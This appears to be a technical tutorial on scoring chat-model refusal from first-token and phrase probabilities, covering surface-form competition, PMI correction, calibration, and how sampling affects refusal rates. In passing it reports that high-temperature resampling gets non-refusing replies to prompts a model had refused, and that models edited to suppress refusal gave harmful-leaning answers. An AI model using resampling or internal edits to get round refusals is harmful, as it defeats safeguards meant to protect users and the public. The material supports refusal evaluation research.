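# Surface-form competition when scoring refusal and compliance by token probability

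## From token probabilities to a refusal score

Developers train chat models, the language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse some requests, such as those for help with violence or fraud. Even so, the models answer some harmful prompts and refuse some harmless ones. To measure refusal, researchers can let the model write a reply and then read it. They can also skip the reply and look at the probabilities the model gives to possible opening words, on the assumption that a model about to write "I can't" or "Sorry" is about to refuse.

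### How a model produces a reply

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands of entries. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open chat model from Meta that *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) examines, needs three tokens for "I can't": "I", then "can" with the space before it, then the apostrophe and "t". For any text so far, the model computes one number for every token in the vocabulary, the token's logit, and a higher logit makes that token a likelier continuation. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit *z* and divides by the total:

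p(i) = e^z(i) / Σ e^z(j), summed over every token j in the vocabulary.

All the probabilities are then positive and add up to 1. A forward pass is one run of the network from input text to this distribution.

Researchers usually work with the natural logarithm of a probability, its log-probability. A probability of 0.5 has a log-probability of −0.69, and 0.01 has −4.61, so values closer to zero mean more likely text. Logarithms help because they turn products into sums, and by the chain rule the probability of a string is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. For example, if "I" has probability 0.6, "can" has 0.5 after "I", and "'t" has 0.9 after "I can", then "I can't" has probability 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.27, and its log-probability is −0.51 − 0.69 − 0.11 = −1.31. A researcher can get this number without generating any text, by appending the phrase to the prompt,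 running one forward pass and reading off the probability at each of the three positions.

A chat model receives the user's request inside a chat template, a fixed set of special markers that show where the user's turn starts and ends and where the assistant's turn begins. The template ends with the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the model's next-token distribution at that point covers the possible first tokens of the reply. The first token or phrase of a reply is called its opener.

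To generate a reply, software picks a token from the distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until the model produces a stop token or the reply reaches a length limit. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. The temperature, T, controls how random the draw is by dividing every logit before the softmax. If only two tokens were possible, with logits 2 and 0, their probabilities would be 0.88 and 0.12 at T = 1, and 0.73 and 0.27 at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the probability of the more likely token approaches 1, which is why "temperature 0" is shorthand for greedy decoding.

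Sampling means that a model can refuse a prompt in one run and answer it in the next. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested four open models on 876 harmful prompts, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures, and had another model label the replies as refusing, partial or complying. At temperature 1.0, the label changed between seeds for 13 to 24% of prompts, depending on the model. It changed for 5 to 12% even at temperature 0, which Larsen attributes to rounding differences on the graphics processors and inconsistency in the labelling model. Higher temperatures make refusals even less reliable. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, took prompts that seven models refused under greedy decoding and sampled new replies at temperature 2. The models still refused 91.9% of the time on average, but with ten samples per prompt, between 14.5 and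 38.2% of those prompts got at least one coherent reply that did not refuse.

### What counts as a refusal

A reply complies if it delivers what the user asked for and refuses if it does not. Delivery is a better test than wording because some replies open with a refusal and then supply the material anyway. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, applied this test to 16 models' replies to 200 harmful prompts. The models withheld what the user wanted in 77% of cases, delivered it in 17% and delivered part of it in 4%; a safety filter outside the model blocked most of the rest. In one in ten refusals, the model never directly declined the request, so a reader had to infer the refusal. In 39% of refusals, the model carried out a safer alternative task, which can look much like help.

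Some replies are hard to classify as refusal or compliance under any definition. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) includes several from models whose internals had been edited to suppress refusals. Asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, one model began "I'm happy to help!" and then explained that the Earth is round. Another answered a request for a bomb tutorial with a recipe based on baking soda and citric acid. A third wrote that it could not provide scripts for illegal activities, then outlined how to break into the facility in the request.

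Labellers follow different rules for such cases, so two teams could publish different refusal rates for identical replies. *ALTSTEER* (2026) instructs its labelling model to count a reply that only suggests an alternative as a full refusal, and one that refuses and then answers as a partial refusal. *RefusalBench* (2026), which uses biological research prompts, reports replies that deflect or answer a modified version of the task separately as "soft" refusals and leaves them out of its headline refusal rate. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) counts general, non-actionable information as a kind of refusal, even though such a reply contains no refusing phrase.

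### From openers to a score

A decoded label marks a generated reply as "refused" or "complied". A person, a program that searches for telltale phrases, or a second language model can assign it. A propensity score is meant to express how likely the model is to refuse the prompt, and is computed from the model's token probabilities without a generated reply. A first-token score uses only the probabilities of the reply's first token, while a phrase score uses the chain rule to compute the probability of phrases such as "I can't".

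Either kind of score requires deciding which openers count as refusal. The list of these openers is called the verbalizer set, a name that comes from an older method of classifying text. Schick and Schütze (2020), in *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference*, used models trained to fill in blanks. To rate a restaurant review from one to five stars, they added a sentence such as "All in all, it was ___" and compared the model's scores for "terrible", "bad", "okay", "good" and "great". They called the function that gives each label its word a verbalizer. Every label had exactly one word, and the added sentence left the model little room to answer in any other way.

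Refusal scoring applies the same idea to the start of the model's own reply instead of a blank. It assigns each label a set of words because people and models can refuse in many ways. For instance, *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) uses eight tokens for refusal, including "I", "Sorry", "cannot" and "unable", and eight for compliance, including "Sure", "Here" and "Step".

The method works best when a model's refusals all begin alike, as they nearly do for some models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, refused 91 of 100 harmful prompts under greedy decoding, and Howard and colleagues found that 87 of those refusals began "I'm sorry, but I". But refusal wording changes between model generations. Li and colleagues found an apology in more than 90% of the refusals of OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024, and in no more than 4% by early 2026, so a token set that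 relies on "Sorry" can become outdated in two years.

Once the refusal set is chosen, the score is computed from its total probability, P. Suppose that right after the chat template a model gives "I" a probability of 0.55, "Sorry" 0.20, "Sure" 0.10 and "Here" 0.05, with the remaining 0.10 spread over the rest of the vocabulary. If the refusal set contains "I" and "Sorry", P is 0.75. The odds are P / (1 − P) = 0.75 / 0.25 = 3, and the log-odds are ln 3 = 1.10. Log-odds are zero when P is one half, positive above it and negative below. They also spread out probabilities near 0 and 1, where many prompts lie. For example, a fall in P from 0.01 to 0.001 changes the probability by only 0.009 but the log-odds by 2.3. The "refusal metric" of Arditi and colleagues, which many later papers use, is the log-odds of a small set of first tokens.

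### Why researchers use the score

The main reason to use a refusal score is that it takes less work than generating and labeling replies. Arditi and colleagues regard a generated reply as the more accurate test and offer their metric as an efficient substitute. The score needs one forward pass over the prompt, while a reply needs another pass for each token, up to 512 in their setup, and then a person or program has to label it. The difference grows when each prompt needs many replies. In *Toxicity Detection for Free*, Hu, Piet and colleagues (2024) sampled 100 replies to each of 200 prompts, or 20,000 in total, to estimate how often Meta's Llama 2 refused them. They concluded that no live service could work this way.

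A score also captures changes that don't affect the label. For example, an intervention might cut the probability of the refusal openers from 0.95 to 0.60 without changing the greedy reply. For this reason, *Steering to Say No* (2026) reports a log-odds score alongside the refusal rate. The paper changes the internal activations of vision-language models to make them refuse chosen topics.

The same property makes rare refusals visible. If a model refuses a prompt once in 200 attempts, greedy decoding will normally show an answer every time, and a batch of 100 samples will contain no refusal in about 61% of cases (0.995 to the power of 100). The forward pass gives the probability of a refusing opener directly, however small it is. Counting samples also has trouble when refusals are very frequent. Hu and colleagues tried to detect toxic prompts by how often the model refused them, but some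 harmless prompts apparently drew a refusal in all 100 samples, so no cut-off on the sampled frequency could catch toxic prompts while keeping false alarms to 1%. Using the logit of "I" instead, they caught 31% of the toxic prompts at that rate. The test had only 100 harmless prompts, so 1% is a single prompt, but the problem with counting samples is general.

The log-odds score is also differentiable, which matters to anyone who wants to train or edit a model against it. A very small change to one weight usually leaves the greedy reply and its label unchanged, so the label's slope is zero almost everywhere, and the label may jump where a token flips. Log-odds, which change smoothly, equal the log of the summed e^z over the refusal set minus the log of the same sum over all other tokens. Their slope is p(i) / P for the logit of a token inside the set and −p(i) / (1 − P) for one outside it.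 In the example above, the slope is 0.55 / 0.75 = 0.73 for "I" and −0.10 / 0.25 = −0.40 for "Sure". Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients in a neural network, uses these slopes to compute the gradient for every weight and internal activation.

Interpretability researchers, who study which parts of a network produce a behaviour, use these scores the most. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* uses its two token sets to trace which components of a model push it towards refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) follows a single token, "I", through the layers of Llama-3.1-8B as a proxy for refusal. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* seeks to explain the log-probability of "I can't". Arditi and colleagues also used the score to filter their data, dropping harmful prompts with log-odds below zero and harmless prompts with log-odds above zero. They then used the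 average score to choose among candidate edits to the model.

First-token scores also have commercial uses. Hu and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on all of Llama 2's first-token logits to make a moderation tool that needs no second model. On ToxicChat, a public set of user prompts, it caught 42.5% of toxic prompts with false alarms held to 0.1%, against 5.3% for LlamaGuard, a separate model built for the task. In *Do Stop Me Now*, Kainan and Zychlinski (2025) wanted to save computing time by stopping refusals and pleasantries after one token. Their classifier, which also uses first-token log-probabilities, sorted about 3,000 chats into four types with 97 to 99.8% accuracy on seven models. Two of these were commercial models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose interfaces return log-probabilities for only the top 20 tokens.

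These results are good, but they are weaker evidence about refusal than they seem. Hu and colleagues checked their classifier against labels of whether the *prompt* was toxic. Kainan and Zychlinski labelled every request from a standard list of harmful prompts as "refusal", whatever the model would actually have written. A classifier can separate harmful requests from harmless ones very well and still predict poorly which requests the model refuses. Hu and colleagues did make one direct comparison with sampled replies, with mixed results. When they split the 200 prompts at the median, the first-token probability of "Sorry" and the sampled frequency of refusal put most prompts on the same side, but the frequency correlated only weakly with the logit of "Sorry".

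A propensity score can therefore rank prompts correctly without accurately measuring how often the model refuses them. Ranking only requires higher scores for prompts the model refuses than for those it answers. For the score to measure how often the model refuses, a refusal probability of 0.75 would have to mean that it refuses about three times in four. That is much harder to achieve when "I" can begin both "I can't help with that" and "I'd be glad to", and when a refusal can begin with a word missing from the list. Does a score read from the opening words agree with the decoded replies on both the ranking of prompts and how often the model refuses them?

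## How different phrasings of one reply divide the probability

When several strings have the same meaning, they split its probability, so each string looks less likely than the meaning is. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this effect in *Surface Form Competition*. Their simplest example is "computer" and "PC". If either word would answer a question, any probability assigned to "PC" is unavailable to "computer", because all the probabilities must add up to 1. Even two spellings that differ by one capital letter compete this way.

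Surface-form competition can cause errors when a researcher scores only one phrasing of each answer, as in multiple-choice tests. The usual method computes the probability of each option given the question and takes the most probable as the model's answer. One question in CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, asks what a man should use to submerge himself in water and offers "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". "Bathtub" would also be right and is a far more common word, so it takes probability from "Whirlpool bath", and a wrong option such as "Puddle" can score higher. Holtzman and colleagues describe a similar failure in GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. When asked which North American nation has the most people, GPT-3 gave "Canada" a lower probability than "USA" but a higher one than "U.S. of A."

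### A correction that divides by a baseline

Holtzman and colleagues proposed judging an option by how much the question raises its probability. The measure is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which for a question x and an answer y is

PMI(x, y) = log [P(y | x) / P(y)].

A rare phrase has a low P(y), so it can score well even if P(y | x) is small. Bayes' rule shows why the measure should also deal with competition. The rule is P(y | x) = P(x | y) P(y) / P(x), and substituting it into the definition gives

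PMI(x, y) = log [P(x | y) / P(x)].

P(x) is the same for every option, so the option with the highest PMI makes the question most probable. "Bathtub" and "Whirlpool bath" can both make the question probable without taking probability from each other, because the question is now the only string scored.

The difficulty is P(y), the probability of a fragment with no text before it. GPT-2 and GPT-3 had no training in estimating this, and Holtzman and colleagues found that the estimates varied wildly. They used the probability of y after a short neutral text from the same task instead, which they called a domain premise. The result is domain-conditional PMI:

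PMI_DC(x, y) = log P(y | x) − log P(y | x_domain).

For the sentence "The bar closed because", the domain premise is "because". For CommonsenseQA, it is "? the answer is:". Suppose "Whirlpool bath" has probability 0.002 after the question and 0.00001 after the domain premise, while "Puddle" has 0.004 and 0.0004. "Puddle" is more probable after the question, but its probability there is only 10 times its probability after the domain premise, compared with 200 times for "Whirlpool bath".

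The correction gave the best or joint-best accuracy on 62.5 to 87% of 16 test sets, depending on which of eight sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3 was tested. With the largest GPT-3, it raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, a science quiz, from 33.2 to 58.0%. It did worse than both alternatives on HellaSwag, where the model has to pick the right continuation of a passage, scoring 53.5% against 57.6% for raw probability and 77.2% for log-probability divided by length. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that HellaSwag's wrong answers are odd even without the passage, and that dividing by the baseline removes this clue.

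To check that competition was the cause, they used COPA, a test that asks for the cause or effect of an event. They swapped the two halves of each item so that the options came first and the model scored one fixed ending. In the original order, for an item about why a bar closed, GPT-3 gave "it was 3 AM" a log-probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30AM" about −20, making the second answer about 55 times less likely even though it is just as good. After the swap, the fixed ending scored about −12 with either answer.

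This example shows how much wording can matter, but the accuracy figures are less convincing. All the scoring methods did equally well on the swapped items, and Holtzman and colleagues concluded that competition had been the main reason for raw probability's lower accuracy. But they note that the methods cannot disagree when there is only one ending to score. The swap also did not reliably improve raw probability's accuracy, which rose for four of the eight models and fell for three, including the largest, where it dropped from 85.2% to 83.6%.

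### What the baseline would be for refusal

To apply the correction to refusal, a researcher needs a baseline prompt, and chat has no obvious one. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) lists three choices for multiple-choice tests: an empty string, the token that marks the start of a text, or a placeholder such as "Answer:". The closest equivalent for a chat model is the chat template with an empty user turn. A model would probably respond with a greeting, so "I can't" would have a tiny and perhaps erratic probability. Averaging the probability of "I can't" over many ordinary requests would be steadier, but the result would depend on which requests the researcher picked.

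When refusal is scored with a single phrase, such as "I can't", subtracting the phrase's baseline log-probability doesn't change how the prompts rank. The phrase is the same after every prompt, so the same number is subtracted from every score. Multiple-choice scoring compares different strings after the same question, and each string has its own baseline, so subtracting it can change the ranking.

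The correction also replaces the probability of refusing with a ratio. If "I can't" has probability 0.02 after the baseline prompt, prompts that give it 0.30 and 0.40 get ratios of 15 and 20. A ratio of 15 means the model is 15 times as likely to open with "I can't" as it is after the baseline prompt. A different baseline would give a different ratio for the same behaviour.

With several phrases, the correction can change their ranking without improving it. Suppose "As an AI" has probability 0.05 after a prompt and 0.001 after the baseline. Its ratio is 50, so it ranks above "I can't", whose ratio is 15, even though the reply is only one-sixth as likely to start with it. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, point out that converting such ratios back into probabilities would require summing over every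 possible string, which they consider unreliable and too computationally demanding. They also object that the correction lowers the score of an answer that suits many questions. If the baseline included harmful requests, it would lower the score of "I can't", which suits nearly all of them.

### When competition cannot change the answer

A correction can raise accuracy for reasons unrelated to competition, so Wiegreffe and colleagues looked for a way to measure competition itself. For each listed option ℓ, they define G(ℓ) as the set of all strings with the same meaning, including ℓ. The amount of competition is the probability that falls on the unlisted synonyms:

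SFC = Σ [P(G(ℓ) | x) − P(ℓ | x)], summed over the listed options.

Nobody can list every synonym, so this sum is usually impossible to compute, but it has an upper limit. If the listed options have a total probability of M, SFC is at most 1 − M, because the synonyms can only share the remaining probability. This holds only if no option is the beginning of another. A list with both "I'm" and "I'm sorry" would count the probability of "I'm sorry" twice.

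The limit gives a simple test. Competition cannot have changed the model's answer if

1 − M < P(top option) − P(second option).

For example, suppose "whirlpool bath" has probability 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35. The remaining probability is 0.10 and the gap between the two answers is 0.20. Even if the whole 0.10 belonged to synonyms of "puddle", that answer's total would be only 0.45, still below 0.55. Some of the remaining probability may belong to strings that mean neither, so an answer that fails the test could still be unaffected by competition.

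Wiegreffe and colleagues tested six models on CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA and MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. Three had learned only to predict the next token. The other three were instruction-tuned, or trained further to follow instructions. Some prompts contained only the question, while others also listed the options, either as plain text or with letters. The table gives MMLU accuracy, in percent, with one solved example in the prompt. Each arrow runs from accuracy with raw probability to accuracy with the PMI correction.

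| Model | Question only: probability on options | Question only: accuracy | Lettered options: probability on options | Lettered options: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B | 2.5 | 33.9 → 34.7 | 97.9 | 27.3 → 27.8 |
| GPT-3 curie | 2.6 | 34.2 → 36.9 | 98.5 | 26.4 → 29.7 |
| GPT-3 davinci | 4.4 | 38.5 → 41.8 | 98.7 | 41.2 → 28.8 |
| davinci-instruct-beta (instruction-tuned) | 3.4 | 38.1 → 42.1 | 97.6 | 40.1 → 30.1 |
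| FLAN-T5 XXL (instruction-tuned) | 3.4 | 34.2 → 39.9 | 99.4 | 54.3 → 38.3 |
| text-davinci-003 (instruction-tuned) | 4.9 | 47.5 → 51.9 | 99.9 | 65.3 → 52.9 |

Lettered options nearly eliminated competition in every model, but two models became less accurate. The drop was larger on CommonsenseQA, where curie fell from 52.4% to 19.6%, about the same as guessing. The lettered format requires a model to match each answer to its letter, which weaker models may not have learned to do. The correction helped all six models when the prompt contained only the question, but with lettered options it lowered the accuracy of four of them by 10 to 16 points.

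When the prompt contained only the question, for at least 96% of each model's answers the check for surface-form competition could not rule out an effect. With lettered options and two solved examples, competition could have changed at most about 4% of the instruction-tuned models' answers on any of the three tests.

### Later tests of the correction

These results are now old. Holtzman and colleagues used models from 2019 and 2020, and Wiegreffe and colleagues ran their GPT-3 experiments in early 2023. The correction has had mixed results in later studies. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for testing language models, compared several scoring methods on 15 models and adopted PMI for three tests, including CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA.

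*How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) measured how clearly each method separated trained models from random guessing. PMI won 66% of its comparisons on 26 models with two billion parameters, but only 17% on three models with seven to nine billion. The paper calls the differences between small and large models suggestive because it tested so few large ones.

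The correction can also fix some errors while introducing others. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) tested it on models that answer questions about images. In one set of questions, accuracy rose from 26.6 to 46.5% when the correct option was the shorter one and fell from 93.4 to 74.5% when it was the longer one. The average gain was half a percentage point. In *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026), three scoring rules produced the same answer only about 60% of the time, so the choice of rule can change the result.

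Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Reversal Blessing*, avoided the baseline by training models to process text from right to left, so they could compute the probability of the question given each answer. Competition between answers should then disappear, as it did in the swapped COPA items. The reversed models beat matching left-to-right models on only 4 of 11 tests. In one pair, accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, was 28.8% for the reversed model and 24.4% for the ordinary one. On HellaSwag, the reversed model had 42.2% and the ordinary one 60.6%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that competition alone cannot explain this pattern.

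Newer models don't reliably put all their probability on valid answers either. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) found that GPT-4o put all its probability on valid answers in some tasks, such as choosing between "Red" and "Blue", but not in word problems. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) asked chat models to choose a number. When the range contained 30 numbers, the valid answers received between 21% and nearly 100% of the probability in the cases kept for analysis. In one excluded case, where the researchers had supplied the start of the reply, Mistral-7B-Instruct gave the valid answers less than 0.01%. Anyone scoring a list of answers therefore has to measure how much probability falls outside it for each model and prompt format.

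### Refusal has no list of options

Refusal and compliance can each be phrased in an open-ended number of ways, so different phrasings compete for probability on both sides. Listing the options in the prompt reduced this competition in multiple-choice tests, but it doesn't help here. Telling the model to choose between "refuse" and "comply" changes the question, and the model's answer may differ from how it would treat the original request.

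Researchers usually write a list of refusals and treat it as complete. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) adds up the probabilities of phrases such as "I cannot" and "It is not ethical", and *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) includes the Swahili "Samahani" alongside "I'm sorry". Such a total normally underestimates the probability of refusal. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) states that the probability of a meaning is at least the sum of the probabilities of the distinct strings found for it. When the strings are only openers, their total is guaranteed to be a lower bound only if every reply that starts with one of them is a refusal.

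The opening tokens of compliant replies are probably harder to list than those of refusals. *SDialog* (2025), a paper on a toolkit for building and studying chat systems, reports that Llama-3 8B gave "I" an average probability of 0.95 as the first token after harmful requests. After harmless requests, the top token was "Here", with an average of 0.26. This lower average could mean that the model spreads its probability widely after each request or that it favours different openers for different requests. In either case, a short list of openers would miss much of the compliance.

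The table below gives invented probabilities for two prompts, A and B. In this example, the opener determines whether the reply refuses, and none of the "other" openers starts with "I".

| Opener | Meaning | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't" | refusal | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| "I'm sorry" | refusal | 0.25 | 0 |
| "Sorry" | refusal | 0.10 | 0 |
| "As an AI" | refusal | 0.05 | 0 |
| "I'd be happy to" | compliance | 0 | 0.15 |
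| "Sure" | compliance | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| "Here" | compliance | 0.10 | 0 |
| Other compliant openers | compliance | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| **All refusals** | | **0.70** | **0.40** |

The model refuses prompt A 70% of the time and prompt B 40% of the time. A score based only on "I can't" is 0.30 for A and 0.40 for B, so it ranks them in the wrong order. The score misses the 0.40 probability that the model refuses A with a different phrase, whereas all refusals of B use "I can't".

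The first token "I" has a probability of 0.55 in both prompts, so it does not distinguish them. In A, that total covers "I can't" and "I'm sorry" but excludes "Sorry" and "As an AI", so the refusal score is too low. In B, it covers "I can't" and "I'd be happy to", so the score is too high because it counts some compliance as refusal. A compliance set has a similar problem, and the inequality of Wiegreffe and colleagues extends to a comparison of two sets.

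### When an underestimate does harm

How much harm an incomplete list does depends on whether it misses the same share of refusals everywhere. Let s be the share of a prompt's refusal probability that the scored phrase captures. Then

log P(phrase) = log P(refusal) + log s.

If s, the share of refusals that use the scored phrasing, is the same for every prompt, the ranking stays correct. For example, if "I can't" always accounts for 60% of refusals, prompts that the model refuses 90%, 50% and 10% of the time will score 0.54, 0.30 and 0.06. These scores understate the refusal rates, so a fixed cut-off would misclassify some prompts. A harmful prompt that the model refuses 70% of the time would score 0.42, which is a log-odds of −0.32. Arditi and colleagues' filter, which drops harmful prompts with log-odds below zero, would discard it.

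Competition between phrasings can only account for moderate underestimates. If a model divided its refusals equally among a thousand phrasings, the log-probability of each would be ln 1000 = 6.9 below that of refusal as a whole. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* used a regression to predict the log-probability of "I can't" in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the cut-off that best separated refused from answered prompts was far lower, at about −28, or less than one in a trillion. Most of that gap must have another cause, such as the regression or the position at which the researchers read the probability.

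If s varies between prompts, the ranking can change. In the invented example, "I can't" accounts for 0.30 / 0.70 = 43% of the refusals for A and all of them for B. The model is 1.75 times as likely to refuse A as B, but the phrase's share of refusals is 2.33 times as large for B, so B scores higher. The order is easiest to reverse when prompts have similar refusal probabilities, because a small difference in s is then enough. Such differences are likely in practice, since "It is not ethical" suits a request for help with fraud better than a request for legal advice, and a prompt in Swahili may get a refusal in Swahili.

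Differences in phrasing can also distort comparisons between models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct usually opens refusals with "I'm sorry, but I", so a score based on the opener "I can't" would make it look much more compliant than a model that refuses equally often but starts with "I can't". Scoring Qwen's opener together with the refusal that follows would divide the probability again, because in the tests by Howard and colleagues Qwen continued with "cannot", "can't" or "don't".

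Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, can change a model's wording without changing how often it refuses. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* measured how individual training examples would affect the probability of "I can't". The researchers added "I can't provide this." to the start of each of the 100 refusal replies to match the scored phrase. Training on these examples could raise the score even for a prompt that the model already refused with "I'm sorry". A higher score could therefore reflect more refusals, a switch to the scored phrase, or both.

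## What it means for a score to agree with decoded replies

Researchers compare the score with labels of the decoded replies to find out whether a higher score means more refusals or only a change of wording. They can check whether the score ranks prompts correctly, whether a cut-off separates refused prompts from answered ones, or whether the score equals the refusal rate. A score can do well on one check and badly on another.

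### Ranking, classification and calibration

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen refused prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen answered one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three refused prompts score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two answered prompts score 0.5 and 0.1. The refused prompt scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

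AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score or taking its logarithm leaves it unchanged. It doesn't depend on the proportion of refused prompts, but it does depend on how hard the prompts are to classify. A test set that mixes requests for bomb instructions with requests for cake recipes will give a higher AUROC than a set of harmful prompts that the model only sometimes refuses.

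Classification requires a cut-off, above which the researcher predicts a refusal. Accuracy is the share of correct predictions, and it can mislead when one label is common. If a model answers 68% of prompts, always predicting an answer is 68% accurate. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

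Suppose a model refuses 32 of 100 prompts, and a cut-off flags 32 prompts as refusals, 22 of them correctly. The predictions and labels agree on 22 refusals and 58 answers, or 80% of prompts. Chance agreement is 0.32² + 0.68² = 0.565, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.565) / 0.435 = 0.54. A rule that always predicts an answer would have a kappa of zero.

A good cut-off for one model may be a bad one for another, even if the scores rank prompts equally well. Howard and colleagues trained a simple classifier for each of seven models to predict, from the model's internal activations just before the reply, whether the greedy reply would refuse. All seven classifiers had an AUROC between 0.992 and 0.996. But the highest cut-off that would miss no more than 0.5% of refusals was 0.03 for Gemma-4-E2B and 0.21 for Qwen2.5-7B.

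A score is calibrated if its values match the observed frequencies, so that prompts scoring 0.3 are refused 30% of the time. To test this, researchers group prompts with similar scores and compare each group's average score with its refusal rate. In the earlier example where "I can't" begins 60% of every prompt's refusals, the score ranks prompts perfectly but is poorly calibrated, which dividing every score by 0.6 would fix. Giving every prompt the average refusal rate as its score produces good calibration but an AUROC of 0.5, because identical scores can't tell prompts apart.

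### Coverage, purity and the probability of refusal

The probability of refusal depends on how likely each opener is and how often replies with that opener refuse. If a list of openers covers every possible reply and no opener is the beginning of another, the law of total probability gives

P(refuse) = Σ P(o) × P(refuse | o), summed over every opener o.

For prompt B in the invented example, "I can't" has probability 0.40 and always leads to a refusal. The other openers never do, so the sum is 0.40. The identity also holds for first tokens. "I" has probability 0.55, and 73% of the replies that start with it (0.40 / 0.55) are refusals, which again gives 0.40. But the 73% isn't in the first-token distribution, so a researcher has to estimate it from replies or from the probabilities of later tokens.

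Adding up the probabilities in a refusal set amounts to assuming that P(refuse | o) is 1 for every opener in the set and 0 for every other opener. Two quantities describe how wrong this is. Purity is the share of replies beginning with a member of the set that are refusals. Coverage is the share of refusals that begin with a member of the set. If P(R) is the set's total probability, the probability that a reply both begins with a member and refuses is P(R) × purity, and it is also P(refuse) × coverage. Therefore

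P(refuse) = P(R) × purity / coverage.

When the refusal set contains only "I", prompts A and B both score 0.55, for different reasons:

| | P(R) | Purity | Coverage | P(refuse) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Prompt B | 0.55 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

The score equals the refusal rate only when purity and coverage are equal. That can happen even if both are low, because the missed refusals and the wrongly counted answers cancel out.

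Taking logarithms gives

log P(R) = log P(refuse) + log coverage − log purity.

This extends the earlier formula for a single phrase, in which s was the coverage and purity was 1. The score ranks prompts correctly if the ratio of coverage to purity is the same for all of them. Coverage and purity for a whole test set are averages, so they can correct the average score but can't show whether the ratio varies between prompts, as it does between A and B.

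### Greedy and sampled labels

The decoding method can change the label that a score has to match. For prompt B, greedy decoding picks "I" (probability 0.55) over "Sure" (0.35). It then picks "can't", which has probability 0.73 after "I", and the reply refuses. Yet 60% of sampled replies comply. The complying replies are split among several openers, each less likely than "I can't", so surface-form competition affects the greedy label as well as the score.

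For prompt B, a score of 0.40 exactly matches how often the model refuses. But the greedy label for B is a refusal, so a cut-off of 0.5 would count the score as an error. Greedy labels are also a poor test of calibration, because they record every prompt as either 0% or 100% refused.

Prompts like B seem to be a minority in common test sets. Howard and colleagues used 2,650 prompts from three collections, the largest of which, WildJailbreak, contains harmful and harmless requests. On WildJailbreak, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct repeated 98.5% of its greedy refusals when sampled at temperature 1, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct repeated 94.2%. Across all three collections, they sampled ten replies to each prompt that a model had refused greedily. Llama gave at least one coherent reply that did not refuse for 3.2% of these prompts, and Qwen did so for 17.2%. These figures leave out prompts that a model answers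 greedily but sometimes refuses when sampled.

Temperature changes the refusal rate because it rescales the probabilities at every step. The table below shows its effect on prompt B, treating the other compliant openers as one token and assuming that no other tokens are possible.

| Decoding | P("I") | P("can't" after "I") | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | – | – | 100% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 61% |
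| Temperature 1 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 40% |
| Temperature 2 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 28% |

A score computed from unscaled probabilities estimates the refusal rate at temperature 1. Rescaling the first token's probabilities isn't enough to estimate the rate at another temperature, because temperature also changes the share of replies starting with "I" that are refusals.

Many systems also discard unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-p sampling keeps only the smallest group of most likely tokens whose total probability reaches p. For prompt B with p = 0.8, it would keep "I" and "Sure" and drop the other first tokens, raising the refusal rate from 40% to 44%. Howard and colleagues used top-p 0.8 for Qwen2.5-7B and a different truncation rule for Llama, so their sampled replies do not come from the full distribution that most scores use.

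At high temperatures, decoded replies may be too incoherent to give a useful refusal rate for comparison. When Howard and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B with its default settings, their filter for incoherent text flagged 70.5% of replies at temperature 1.5 and nearly all at temperature 2.

### How many replies a refusal frequency needs

A sampled refusal frequency is only an estimate. If the true refusal probability is p and a researcher samples n independent replies, the standard error, or typical size of the error, is

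√(p(1 − p) / n).

For prompt B, where p is 0.40, the standard error is 0.155 with 10 replies and 0.049 with 100. The approximate 95% range is 40% ± 30 points with 10 replies and 40% ± 10 points with 100. With 10 replies, there is a 17% chance that more than half will be refusals even though the model usually complies. Even a perfect score would typically differ from the ten-reply frequency by about 15 points on a prompt like this.

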